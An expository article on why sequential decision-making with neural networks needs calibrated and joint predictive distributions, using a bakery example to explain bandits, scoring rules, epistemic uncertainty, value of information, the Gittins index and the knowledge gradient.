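# Uncertainty in decision-making with neural networks: why sequential choice needs calibrated and joint predictions

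## Predictions, uncertainty and repeated choice

Decision-making under uncertainty with neural networks concerns systems that choose repeatedly, observe each result, and use a neural network to predict the result of the next choice. The subject draws on machine learning, statistics and operations research. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) gives applications such as ad placement, website optimisation and packet routing as modern cases of a problem that dates back to the 1930s. A system that chooses repeatedly has to estimate both how good each option is and how much it would learn from trying that option. Standard training aims for accurate predictions on individual inputs, but a network can predict those accurately and still be a poor guide to what to try next.

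A bakery owner decides every evening how many loaves to bake for the following day. If there are too many, some go to waste, and if there are too few, some customers go elsewhere. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. The owner sees sales but not demand. *Thompson Sampling for Repeated Newsvendor* (2025) writes the observation as $Y_t = \min\{D_t, y_t\}$, where $D_t$ is the demand on day $t$ and $y_t$ is the quantity ordered. If the bakery makes 30 loaves and 45 people want one, the owner records 30 sales, the same as if only 30 people had come, whereas baking 50 loaves would have led to 45 recorded sales.

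So today's choice limits what tomorrow's data can contain. If a bakery always makes 30 loaves, its records will never include a day with 45 sales for a network to learn from, however many years they cover. *On the Hardness of Inventory Management with Censored Demand Data* (2017) cites a result of Lariviere and Porteus that, for one family of demand distributions, the best policy is to stock extra in order to learn about demand. The same work found that hidden demand costs about ten times as much as planning without regard to learning. It advises managers to focus on measuring lost sales, which can be worth more than experimenting with stock levels.

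### From an input to a predictive distribution

The network's input might be the weekday, the weather forecast and the number of loaves baked. Layers of adjustable parameters turn these into a score for each possible outcome. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If the outcomes "sold out by noon", "sold out by closing" and "loaves left over" have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These probabilities are the network's predictive distribution for that input. The owner can get a distribution for each batch size, weight the profit from each outcome by its probability, and compare the expected profits.

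Training changes the network's parameters to lower a penalty on past examples. The penalty is usually the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the outcome that occurred. In the example, the log loss is 0.41 nats if the bread sells out by noon and 2.41 nats if loaves are left over.

### Bandits and Markov decision processes

Now suppose the counter has one free place and the owner has several new pastries to try in it. Each day the owner sells one of them and learns what that one earned, and nothing about the others. This is a bandit, a repeated choice among actions with unknown average rewards in which only the chosen action's reward comes to light. Collecting informative data and earning a high reward become competing goals, as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) puts it. (The loaves are a slightly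 easier case. An owner who bakes 50 and sells 45 also knows what a batch of 48 would have earned.)

Regret measures the cost of not knowing the best action from the start. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) defines it over $T$ rounds as

$$R_T = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_{j(t)},$$

where $\mu^*$ is the highest average reward and $\mu_{j(t)}$ the average reward of the action chosen in round $t$. If one pastry earns 50 a day on average and another 40, an owner who sells the weaker one on 10 days out of 100 has a regret of 100. An owner who always repeats whatever has earned most so far can do much worse. The better pastry may meet a wet Monday on its only trial, never get another, and cost the bakery 10 a day from then on. Some regret is unavoidable. For strategies that do well across all problems of this type, a classical result of Lai and Robbins shows that regret on a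 fixed problem grows at least as fast as the logarithm of $T$. Against the hardest problem for each $T$, the best achievable rate is $\sqrt{AT}$ for $A$ actions.

Unlike pastries, jam keeps, so a jar left unsold today changes what the owner should order tomorrow. A Markov decision process describes such choices. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) lists its parts: a set of states (here, the jars on the shelf), a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions given the state. A policy's value function gives the expected total future reward from a state, or from taking an action in that state. In this total, a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a policy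 that earns 100 a day for ever has a value of 1,000.

Errors in the predicted probabilities cause errors in these values. In an example from the same paper, a good state has a reward of 1, a bad state has a reward of −1, and an action leads to the good state 80% of the time. The action's expected reward is 0.6, but a model that predicts a 60% chance of the good state estimates it as 0.2. Predicting a zero chance is more harmful, because the agent may then never take the action and never collect the data that would correct the model.

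### Calibration, sharpness and scoring rules

A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events given an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another gives the base rate of 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps people plan for wet and dry days.

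Their Brier scores differ. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. It is exactly the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days given that forecast. The refinement score measures how much the outcome varies among days with the same forecast.

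| Forecast before wet days | Forecast before dry days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The forecaster in the last row is miscalibrated but still far more useful than the one who always forecasts the base rate. Anyone who notices that it always rains after a forecast of 75% can correct the number, whereas a constant 50% gives no way to tell rainy days from dry ones. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run whatever the weather does, so calibration alone is poor evidence of knowledge.

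The base-rate forecaster lacks sharpness, which is the concentration of the predictive distributions. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated 10,000 rounds with four forecasters, of whom one was ideal, one always issued the long-run distribution, and two had built-in biases. A standard calibration check looked essentially the same for all four. They recommend seeking the sharpest forecasts subject to calibration. The calibration condition matters because a forecaster who announces certain rain every day is as sharp as possible but wrong half the time.

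A proper scoring rule rewards both qualities in a single number. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines it as a penalty whose expected value is lowest when forecasters state the distribution they believe. If a forecaster thinks rain is 70% likely, the expected penalty under the Brier score is 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not proper, because the expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%. Log loss is proper, which is one reason it suits training.

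Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, show that the split into calibration and refinement holds for proper scoring rules generally, and they connect it to decisions. Any decision problem generates a proper scoring rule, which is the loss from taking the action that is best according to the forecast. The calibration part of that score is exactly how much lower the loss would have been if the decision-maker had first corrected each forecast to the observed frequency. Even with unlimited data, two proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, so Waghmare and Ziegel advise choosing the rule to fit the application.

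### Chance and missing knowledge

A forecast of 50% may be the best that anyone could give, or it may reflect a lack of data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome and remains however much data the forecaster gathers. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data could remove. The distinction came into machine learning from risk analysis and reliability engineering, and a survey by Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, made it widely known in the field.

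Suppose the bakery has sold a white loaf for years, and it sells out on half of days with no known pattern. The owner is also considering selling a rye loaf. In some towns rye sells out on 90% of days and in others on 10%, and the owner has no idea which sort of town this is. The chance of selling out tomorrow is 50% for both loaves.

Bayesian statistics keeps the two cases apart. The prior is the set of probabilities held over possible environments before the data come in, here one half for each sort of town. The posterior is the same set after taking the data into account. The posterior predictive distribution averages the predictions of all the environments, each weighted by its posterior probability:

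$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid x, \theta)\, P(\theta \mid D),$$

where $x$ is the input, $D$ the data and $\theta$ a possible environment (an integral replaces the sum when the environments form a continuum). If the rye sells out on its first day, the posterior probability of a rye-loving town rises to 0.9 and the forecast for the next day to 0.82. One more sell-out of the white loaf leaves its forecast at 50%.

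A softmax output corresponds to the left-hand side of the formula, which is only the average. Quite different sets of environments can produce the same average. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a drawing that a network labels "rabbit" or "duck" with probability 0.5 each. The output is the same whether people are split over the drawing or the network has had too few examples.

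The difference appears once the prediction covers more than one outcome. A marginal prediction is a predictive distribution for one outcome at one input. A joint prediction is a predictive distribution over several outcomes together, including how they depend on one another. The chance of selling out on both of the next two days is 0.25 for the white loaf and 0.41 for the rye, since a rye sell-out on the first day makes another likely. Multiplying the marginal probabilities for the two days gives 0.25 for each loaf, which misses a difference that can matter a good deal for decisions.

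### A disputed boundary

The line between chance and missing knowledge depends on the model. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a die roll, which is pure chance until someone measures all the relevant physical quantities and fully predictable after that. Sales of the white loaf might likewise turn out to follow the school calendar, once the calendar becomes an input. Some researchers count as aleatoric everything that the best model in a chosen class cannot predict, while others count only what no model could predict from the same inputs. They disagree, for example, about the errors caused by fitting a straight line to curved data.

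Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, collect conflicts of this kind. In one, a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one giving an event probability 0 and the other probability 1. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if researchers measure it by disagreement between models, but close to its minimum if they measure it by the number of models still possible. The paper also cites experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two uncertainties had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, which could mean that both captured the same thing. But Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that the true quantities may themselves be correlated, for instance where a model errs mostly on ambiguous inputs, so the high correlations are weaker evidence than they look.

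Few of the critics want to ban the terms. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that they convey a rough intention and are useful for choosing which data to label, provided that authors say exactly what they mean. Paplhám and colleagues give a practical reason for this precision: when they compared fourteen methods on several tasks that researchers use to test epistemic uncertainty, some methods near the top on one task were near the bottom on another.

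By the standard definition, epistemic uncertainty is whatever vanishes with more training data. For repeated choice, the most serious objection concerns the phrase "more data". *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that how much uncertainty is reducible depends on the loss that matters, the learning method and the policy for gathering data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves the point about data as a theorem. Suppose the bakery has only ever opened on weekdays, when it has an even chance of selling out, and Sunday trade depends on something that weekday sales do not reveal. The field's standard measure of epistemic uncertainty is the information that the unknown environment carries about the outcome, and by this measure all the uncertainty about Sunday is epistemic. Yet a thousand more weekdays would not reduce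 it, while in the noiseless case a single Sunday would remove it entirely. No classification can therefore satisfy both the standard measure and the standard definition.

Young proposes to separate uncertainty that more of the same data would remove from uncertainty that only a different source of data would remove. The distinction is less sharp if the bakery occasionally opens on a Sunday, because more of the same data would then eventually remove the uncertainty about Sundays. This would be slow, since the number of days needed is inversely proportional to the share that are Sundays. An agent that chooses its own actions does not have to wait, because it can decide to open on a Sunday.

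## Calculating what a trial is worth

Opening on a Sunday costs the bakery a day's wages, so it makes sense only if what the owner learns leads to better decisions afterwards. Howard showed how to put a number on this in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Suppose an agent can observe a result $Y$ before choosing an action $a$ with payoff $r_a$. The value of information is the best expected payoff after the observation, averaged over the possible results, minus the best expected payoff now and minus the cost $c$ of observing:

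$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_Y\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[r_a \mid Y]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[r_a] - c.$$

Leaving its cost aside, a trial's value can never be negative, because the agent can ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway. The value is zero when the same action would be best whatever the result. For example, a bakery whose lease forbids Sunday trading gains nothing from finding out how many people would come on a Sunday, however unsure the owner is. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) write in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* that bits of information are a means to reward and not an end, so an agent has to weigh the cost of each bit against its benefit.

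### Two coins

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) includes a bandit problem that shows the calculation in its simplest form. The smallest version has two coins, and each flip that lands heads earns a reward of 1. The agent knows that one coin is fair. The other either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability. The agent has ten flips and chooses a coin for each.

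Flipping the fair coin every time earns 5 on average. Suppose the agent tries the unknown coin first. That flip earns 0.5 on average. If it lands heads, the agent keeps the coin and collects 9 more, and if it lands tails, the agent goes back to the fair coin and expects 4.5. The total is

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 9 + 0.5 \times 4.5 = 7.25.$$

In the formula, the better coin's expected payoff is 0.5 per flip before the trial. After the trial, it is either 1 or 0.5, which averages 0.75. The trial is therefore worth 0.25 for each of the nine later flips, or 2.25 in total. You lose nothing by running it, because both coins have the same expected payoff on the first flip.

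Trials are less attractive when the familiar option is good. Suppose the known coin lands heads 90% of the time. Trying the unknown coin then gives up an average of 0.4 on the first flip and gains an average of 0.05 on each later one. With ten flips the agent comes out ahead by 0.05, with nine it breaks even, and with fewer it loses. The value of a trial therefore depends on how many later decisions it will inform, as well as on how much the agent does not know.

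Suppose the agent's model instead treats the unknown coin's flips as independent. The model predicts heads with probability 0.5 for both the fair coin and the unknown coin, which is the right marginal prediction given what the agent knows at the start. But after the unknown coin lands heads, the model still predicts 0.5 for its next flip. The best expected payoff is then the same before and after the trial, so the calculated value of information is zero. The model's joint prediction is wrong because it gives the unknown coin a 0.25 probability of landing heads twice in a row, when the correct probability is 0.5. In the original version there are $K$ coins, all but one of them fair. An agent that only matches the marginal predictions can do no better than pick among them at random, and Wen and colleagues point out that it will need a number of flips proportional to $K$ to find the informative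 one.

### Learning about one option from another

A trial of one option can also be useful for what it reveals about another. Suppose the bakery has a shop and a market stall, and the owner may replace one of the shop's products with bagels. In some convenient unit, the owner's beliefs about the resulting change in the shop's daily profit follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Leaving the shop unchanged is worth 0. The owner can test bagels at the stall, where the change in profit also has mean 0 and variance 1, and the test is long enough to reveal the change at the stall exactly.

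Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two changes, which is positive here (and the two are jointly normal). If the stall's profit changes by $z$, the owner's estimate for the shop moves from 0 to $\rho z$, and the owner switches to bagels if the estimate is above zero. For each later day in the shop, the test is worth

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, \rho Z)] = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399\,\rho,$$

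where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. At a correlation of 0.9 that is 0.359 a day, or about 36 over a hundred days, which the owner can compare with the cost of the test. At a correlation of 0 the test is worth nothing to the shop.

The marginal predictions for the shop and the stall are the same in both cases. A separate mean and variance for each input are therefore not enough to distinguish a valuable test from a useless one, even if the network gets every mean and variance exactly right. Testing the option in question is not always best, either. A direct test in the shop with a noise variance of 1 would be worth 0.282 a day, less than the exact test at the stall.

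### Planning over every possible history

So far the agent has made one observation and then stopped learning. Usually later trials are informative too, and the agent can choose the second in the light of the first. The exact solution treats the whole history $h$ of actions and observations as the state. With $n$ choices left, the value of a history is

$$V_n(h) = \max_a \sum_o P(o \mid h, a)\,\big[r(a,o) + \gamma V_{n-1}(hao)\big], \qquad V_0(h) = 0,$$

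where $o$ is the next observation, $hao$ is the history with one more action and observation added, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The probability $P(o \mid h, a)$ is the posterior predictive distribution, so it takes into account everything the agent would have learnt by that point. When the environment is a Markov decision process with unknown dynamics, the observation is the next state and the problem is called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, explain that choosing the action with the highest value in this larger problem is the best the agent can do given its prior.

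With two flips left and no discounting, starting with the unknown coin gives 0.5 on average now and then either 1 or 0.5, which averages 0.75, for an expected total of 1.25. Starting with the fair coin gives an expected total of 1. The recursion needs no separate bonus for exploring, because $V_{n-1}$ already includes the benefit of knowing more.

The recursion uses one-step predictions for every history the agent might reach. Multiplying these predictions along a path gives a joint prediction for the whole path. If the joint prediction is bad, even perfect planning cannot correct it. For example, if the model treats the unknown coin's flips as independent, the recursion returns a value of 5 for ten flips, and the agent has no reason to try the coin.

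The calculation is difficult because there are so many histories. With $A$ actions and $O$ possible observations, there are $(AO)^n$ histories of length $n$. Ten flips with a choice of two coins give over a million, and ten actions with ten outcomes each give $10^{20}$ after ten steps. Some problems are easier because many histories lead to the same posterior. For coins, only the number of heads and tails from each coin matters, which reduces the million histories to 286 cases. Ten flips with a choice of ten coins still give 20 million cases, and this kind of reduction is not usually possible for a neural network whose predictions depend on exactly which inputs it has seen.

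Approximate methods explore only part of this tree. *Tree Exploration for Bayesian RL Exploration* (2009) uses upper and lower bounds on the value of future situations to decide which branches to expand. BAMCP, an algorithm by Guez and colleagues, uses sampling instead. For each simulation, it draws one possible environment from the posterior and plays out a future in it. It favours actions that have done well in earlier simulations or that it has seldom tried, and it records the average return on each branch.

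BAMCP saves computation by never updating the posterior during a simulation, yet its averages are still correct. In the two-coin example, half the simulations draw a coin that always lands heads, and only those can reach the branch where the unknown coin has landed heads. The average on that branch therefore reflects what the agent would know after seeing heads. Guez and colleagues prove that the estimated values approach the optimal ones, to within a chosen precision, as the number of simulations grows.

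### The Gittins index

One class of bandits can be solved exactly without the tree. The agent must have a known prior and take one action at a time. The actions must be independent, so that trying one reveals nothing about the others, and an action must not change while the agent isn't taking it. In the standard version, the problem also continues forever with a constant discount factor.

Under these conditions each action has a Gittins index, which is the guaranteed payment per round that would make the agent indifferent between taking the payment forever and trying the action with the option of switching to the payment later. The optimal policy is to always take the action with the highest index. Each index depends on only one action, so a problem with ten coins needs ten small calculations instead of one very large one.

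For the unknown coin, let the guaranteed payment be $\lambda$. If the coin always lands heads, the agent keeps it and receives 1 in every round. If it always lands tails, the agent receives nothing in the first round and $\lambda$ from then on. Setting the two options equal gives

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\gamma} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\gamma\lambda}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{2-\gamma}.$$

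With a discount factor of 0.9, the index is 0.909. The agent should try the unknown coin if the alternative lands heads 90% of the time, but not if it lands heads 92% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.5, which makes the future matter much less, the index is 0.667.

The same idea solves some search problems. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) gives an example in which an agent has a prize of 10 and can pay 1 to open each of two boxes, but can keep only one prize. Box A contains 14 with probability one half, box B contains 18 with probability one fifth, and each is otherwise empty. If the agent could open only one box, it should choose A, for an expected gain of 1 after costs compared with 0.6 for B. But it can open the other box if the first is empty, so it should start with B, which gives an average of 11.4 after costs compared with 11.3 for starting with A.

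In this problem, a box's index is the prize in hand at which opening it would just break even. The index is 12 for A and 13 for B, so the Gittins rule correctly opens B first. Looking only one step ahead loses just 0.1 here, but Scully and Terenin cite cases in which the loss is arbitrarily large.

Many of the problems for which people use neural networks do not meet the independence condition, because a network generalises from one input to another. A trial of one option therefore changes the network's predictions for others. An index calculated for the bakery's stall alone would leave out what the bakery could learn about the shop from the stall. Scully and Terenin nevertheless recommend the index as a design principle for harder problems. They report strong results in Bayesian optimisation, the search for the best input to a function that takes substantial resources to evaluate, although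 the index is not guaranteed to be optimal there.

### Looking one step ahead

A cheaper approach is to calculate the value of the next observation as if it were the last. Powell and Ryzhov (2018), in *Optimal Learning*, call this value the knowledge gradient. Suppose the agent's beliefs about the options are independent and normal, with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$ for option $x$, and that a measurement has noise with variance $\sigma_W^2$. The estimate for $x$ will then move by a random amount with standard deviation $\tilde\sigma_x = \sigma_x^2/\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_W^2}$. The knowledge gradient is

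$$\text{KG}_x = \tilde\sigma_x\, f\!\left(-\frac{|\mu_x - \max_{x' \neq x}\mu_{x'}|}{\tilde\sigma_x}\right), \qquad f(z) = z\Phi(z) + \varphi(z),$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density. The fraction is the distance between the option and its best competitor, measured in units of how far the estimate is likely to move. When they are level, $f(0) = 0.399$, the same number as in the bagel example. Powell and Ryzhov work through a case with five options and a noise variance of 1:

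| Option | Estimated value | Variance of belief | Knowledge gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 16 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 22 | 9 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 24 | 25 | 0.573 |
| 4 | 26 | 9 | 0.405 |
| 5 | 28 | 16 | 0.749 |

Measuring option 3 is worth more than measuring option 4, even though option 3 has a lower estimate, because the agent knows less about it. Option 5 is the most useful to measure because it is uncertain and close to the point where a bad result would change the agent's choice.

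Choosing the option with the largest knowledge gradient is optimal if one measurement remains before a final choice, and it eventually finds the best option if measurements are unlimited. When every trial also earns a reward, the agent can value a trial as its expected reward plus its knowledge gradient multiplied by the number of later decisions. *The Knowledge Gradient Algorithm for a General Class of Online Learning Problems* develops a one-step policy for this setting that can also use correlated beliefs. In the paper's experiments, the policy was competitive with the best known approximation to the optimal policy on classic bandits, and it beat many other methods when the beliefs were correlated.

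The method fails when a single observation cannot change the decision but several could. The rye loaf sells out on 90% of days in some towns and 10% in others, and the two kinds of town are equally likely. Suppose the only alternative is a sourdough that sells out on 85% of days, there is room for only one of them, and each sell-out is worth 1. One sell-out raises the forecast for the rye only to 0.82, still below 0.85, so one trial is worth zero. After two sell-outs, which happen with probability 0.41, the forecast is 0.89 and the owner should switch. Two trials are therefore worth about 0.0165 for each later day.

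An owner who looks only one step ahead will never try the rye, even with years of trading ahead, because zero multiplied by any number of days is still zero. A better plan is to try the rye, give it a second day if it sells out, and keep it if it sells out again. Over 100 days, this plan produces about 1.25 more sell-outs on average than staying with the sourdough, after allowing for the sales lost during the trial.

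Radner and Stiglitz showed in 1984 that the value of information need not have diminishing returns. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows that whether returns diminish depends on how one measures the amount of information. They always diminish under one natural measure and almost never do under another. For repeated measurements, Powell and Ryzhov describe an S-shaped curve, in which the first few noisy measurements are worth almost nothing, the next few are worth much more, and only then do returns diminish. Their claim that this always happens when a trial can only succeed or fail is too strong, because the unknown coin has only two outcomes and its first flip provides all the information, so returns diminish from the start.

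One remedy is to consider blocks of repeated measurements and choose the block with the highest value per measurement. For the rye, the best block is two trials, worth about 0.008 each per later day, compared with 0.006 each for three. The calculation assumes that the agent has enough measurements left to complete the block. *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information* (2010) found that returns diminish in several classes of problem once the agent has measured each option often enough, but an agent with few measurements may never reach that point. In Powell and Ryzhov's example of 50 measurements and 50 options, measuring every option once is best when noise is low, but when noise is high it is better to pick eight options arbitrarily and measure only those.

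### Bayesian Q-learning

Value of information entered reinforcement learning early, with Dearden, Friedman and Russell (1998), in *Bayesian Q-learning*. Ordinary Q-learning keeps one number for each action in each state, its estimated value if the agent acts optimally afterwards. The Bayesian version keeps a probability distribution over each of these values. It then asks how much the agent would gain from learning the true value $\mu^*$ of an action $a$:

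$$\text{Gain}_a(\mu^*) = \begin{cases} m_2 - \mu^* & \text{if } a \text{ is the current best action and } \mu^* < m_2,\\ \mu^* - m_1 & \text{if } a \text{ is another action and } \mu^* > m_1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the highest and second-highest estimates. If these are 10 and 8, then discovering that the best action is really worth 5 gains 3, because the agent can switch to the second. Discovering that the second is worth 9 gains nothing. The algorithm averages the gain over its beliefs about $\mu^*$, adds the result to the action's estimated value, and takes the action with the highest total.

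This average is the value of perfect information. It overstates the value of one trial, but it can be positive even when one trial is too weak to change the decision. Knowing for certain which sort of town the bakery is in would be worth 0.025 a day, although the first day of rye sales is worth nothing on its own.

Dearden and colleagues tested the method on three small problems, with ten runs each and settings tuned for every method. In the largest, a maze with 264 states, the agent had to collect flags before reaching the goal. Over the first 20,000 steps, the better of the method's two versions earned an average of 818, compared with 269 for IEQL+, which adds a bonus for uncertain actions and passes it back to earlier states. Over the next 20,000 steps, its lead over the best competitor was much smaller, at 1,100 to 1,024. That competitor was a simple rule that chooses actions at random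 but favours those with high estimates. On the smallest problem, a chain of states, IEQL+ did better from the start.

The method is not guaranteed to try every action often enough to find the best policy. It can neglect some actions altogether because it values each piece of information as if no more learning would follow. *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization* reports that looking further ahead leads to better choices. In the same maze, BAMCP later scored 965, compared with 818 for Bayesian Q-learning, using up to 1.5 seconds of planning per step. Guez and colleagues took the 818 figure from an earlier publication that gave no timings, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from extra computation.

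Bayesian Q-learning also treats the agent's beliefs about different states and actions as independent. Dearden and colleagues acknowledged that this is probably wrong, since the value of a state depends on the values of the states that follow it. They suggested that the method could handle large problems by using the means and variances from a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its parameters. Means and variances for separate inputs would let an agent estimate what it might gain by learning the value of each action, but the agent could not use them to work out how a trial in one state should change its decisions in another.

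## Deciding whether separate predictions are enough

Wen and colleagues argue in *From Predictions to Decisions* that a broad class of decisions needs accurate joint predictions, not just good marginal ones. They support this with a guarantee for decisions about a fixed set of outcomes, two examples, a theorem about memory and a bound on regret, some of which are much stronger than others.

### Scoring several outcomes together

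Log loss extends directly from one outcome to several. If a model gives probability $\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau)$ to the $\tau$ outcomes that occurred at inputs $x_1,\dots,x_\tau$, its joint log loss is

$$\ell_\tau = -\ln \hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau \mid x_1,\dots,x_\tau).$$

For ten flips of the coin that either always lands heads or always lands tails, a correct joint prediction gives ten heads and ten tails a probability of 0.5 each, so its log loss is 0.69 nats either way. A model that treats the flips as independent gives each of those sequences a probability of 1 in 1,024, so its log loss is 6.93 nats. On a single flip, both models have a log loss of 0.69 nats.

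The joint loss also equals the sum of the losses on each outcome when the model updates on every outcome before predicting the next. The correct model has a loss of 0.69 on the first flip and zero on the other nine, because the first flip shows which coin is being used. The independent model has a loss of 0.69 on every flip. Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022) conclude from this in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference* that marginal loss measures how well a model will do if it stays fixed after training, while joint loss measures how well it will do if it keeps learning.

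Predicting dependence can make a model worse when the outcomes are independent. If the coin is actually fair, a model that predicts either all heads or all tails will almost certainly have assigned probability zero to the observed sequence, which makes its loss infinite.

Even the best possible model has some loss, so Wen and colleagues measure the excess. Let $\bar P$ be the exact posterior predictive distribution. The expected extra loss from using $\hat P$ instead is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

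$$\text{KL}(\bar P \,\|\, \hat P) = \sum_{y} \bar P(y) \ln \frac{\bar P(y)}{\hat P(y)},$$

where $y$ runs over all possible sequences of outcomes. For the ten flips it is 6.24 nats. Nobody can compute it from data alone, because it requires the exact posterior, but it ranks models in the same order as expected log loss does.

### A guarantee for any reward

Suppose an agent chooses one action, and its reward, between 0 and 1, depends on $\tau$ outcomes. The agent takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its own joint prediction. Wen and colleagues prove that this action's expected reward is at most

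$$\sqrt{2\,\mathbb{E}[\text{KL}(\bar P \,\|\, \hat P)]}$$

below the best achievable. An expected divergence of 0.02 nats guarantees a shortfall of no more than 0.2, and 0.005 nats guarantees 0.1. Above 0.5 nats the guarantee is empty, because no shortfall can exceed 1.

The proof is short. Let $a^*$ be the best action according to $\bar P$ and $\hat a$ the action the agent takes. According to $\hat P$, action $\hat a$ is at least as good as $a^*$, so

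$$\sum_y \bar P(y)\,[r(a^*,y) - r(\hat a,y)] \;\le\; \sum_y \big(\bar P(y) - \hat P(y)\big)\,[r(a^*,y) - r(\hat a,y)] \;\le\; \sum_y \big|\bar P(y) - \hat P(y)\big|.$$

The last step holds because the difference between two rewards lies between −1 and 1. Pinsker's inequality bounds the final sum by $\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$, and averaging over data and inputs gives the result. (The printed proof applies the bound to $r(a^*,y)$ alone and so skips a step, but the result is correct.)

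The guarantee holds for every reward function, which makes it useful when nobody knows how the predictions will be used. But it covers only a single choice, and it holds on average over inputs drawn from a fixed distribution, whereas an agent that explores chooses its own inputs.

*Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bag of $M$ coins, each with its own unknown chance of heads, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A tester draws $\tau$ coins at random, and a model predicts the flips as if they were all independent. When $\tau$ is much smaller than $M$, the same coin rarely comes up twice, so the model's joint loss exceeds the best possible by only something of order $\tau^3/M$. With 1,000 coins and ten draws, the excess is about 0.0025 nats, which guarantees a decision about those ten flips within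 about 0.07 of the best.

Now the agent picks the coins and tries to get as many heads as it can. Under the independent model, it never learns which coins are good, so it averages 0.5 heads per flip however long it plays, while an agent that learns could eventually average close to 1. A low joint loss is therefore evidence of good exploration only if the test includes related inputs. This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues, with whom Wen and colleagues disagree, found that joint scores added little to marginal ones in practice.

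### Choosing a combination

The first of the two examples is a system that recommends two films and succeeds if the user likes at least one. There are two types of user, equally common, and the system does not know which type it is dealing with. The probabilities of liking each film are:

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type of user | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
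| Second type of user | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Unknown user | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Films 3 and 4 have the best marginal predictions, but a user of either type has a 13% chance of liking neither ($0.27 \times 0.50$). Films 1 and 2 have worse marginal predictions, but the chance that any given user likes neither is only about 1 in 22,000.

Multiplying the marginal probabilities gives a 75% chance of success for films 1 and 2 and 85% for films 3 and 4, so a system that assumes independence picks the wrong pair. Once the type is known, a user's opinions of different films are independent. The dependence comes entirely from the system's uncertainty about the type, so it is easy to overlook in data that look independent.

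The example's conclusion depends on the goal. If the goal were to maximise the number of films the user likes, films 3 and 4 would be the right choice, with an average of 1.23 against 1, and the system would need only the marginal predictions.

In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues prove the same idea as a theorem. For any number of outcomes $\tau$, there is a decision in which an agent with perfect marginal predictions does no better than one choosing at random. In their construction (for even $\tau$), the outcomes are all +1 or all −1, with equal probability. The agent picks a sequence of $\tau$ signs and earns 1 minus the square of the average product of signs and outcomes. Any sequence with equal numbers of plus and minus signs earns 1. An agent that assumes independence expects $1 - 1/\tau$ from every sequence, so its marginal predictions don't help it rank them. If it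 picks at random, it averages $1 - 1/\tau$, which means it loses half the reward when there are two outcomes but only a tenth when there are ten.

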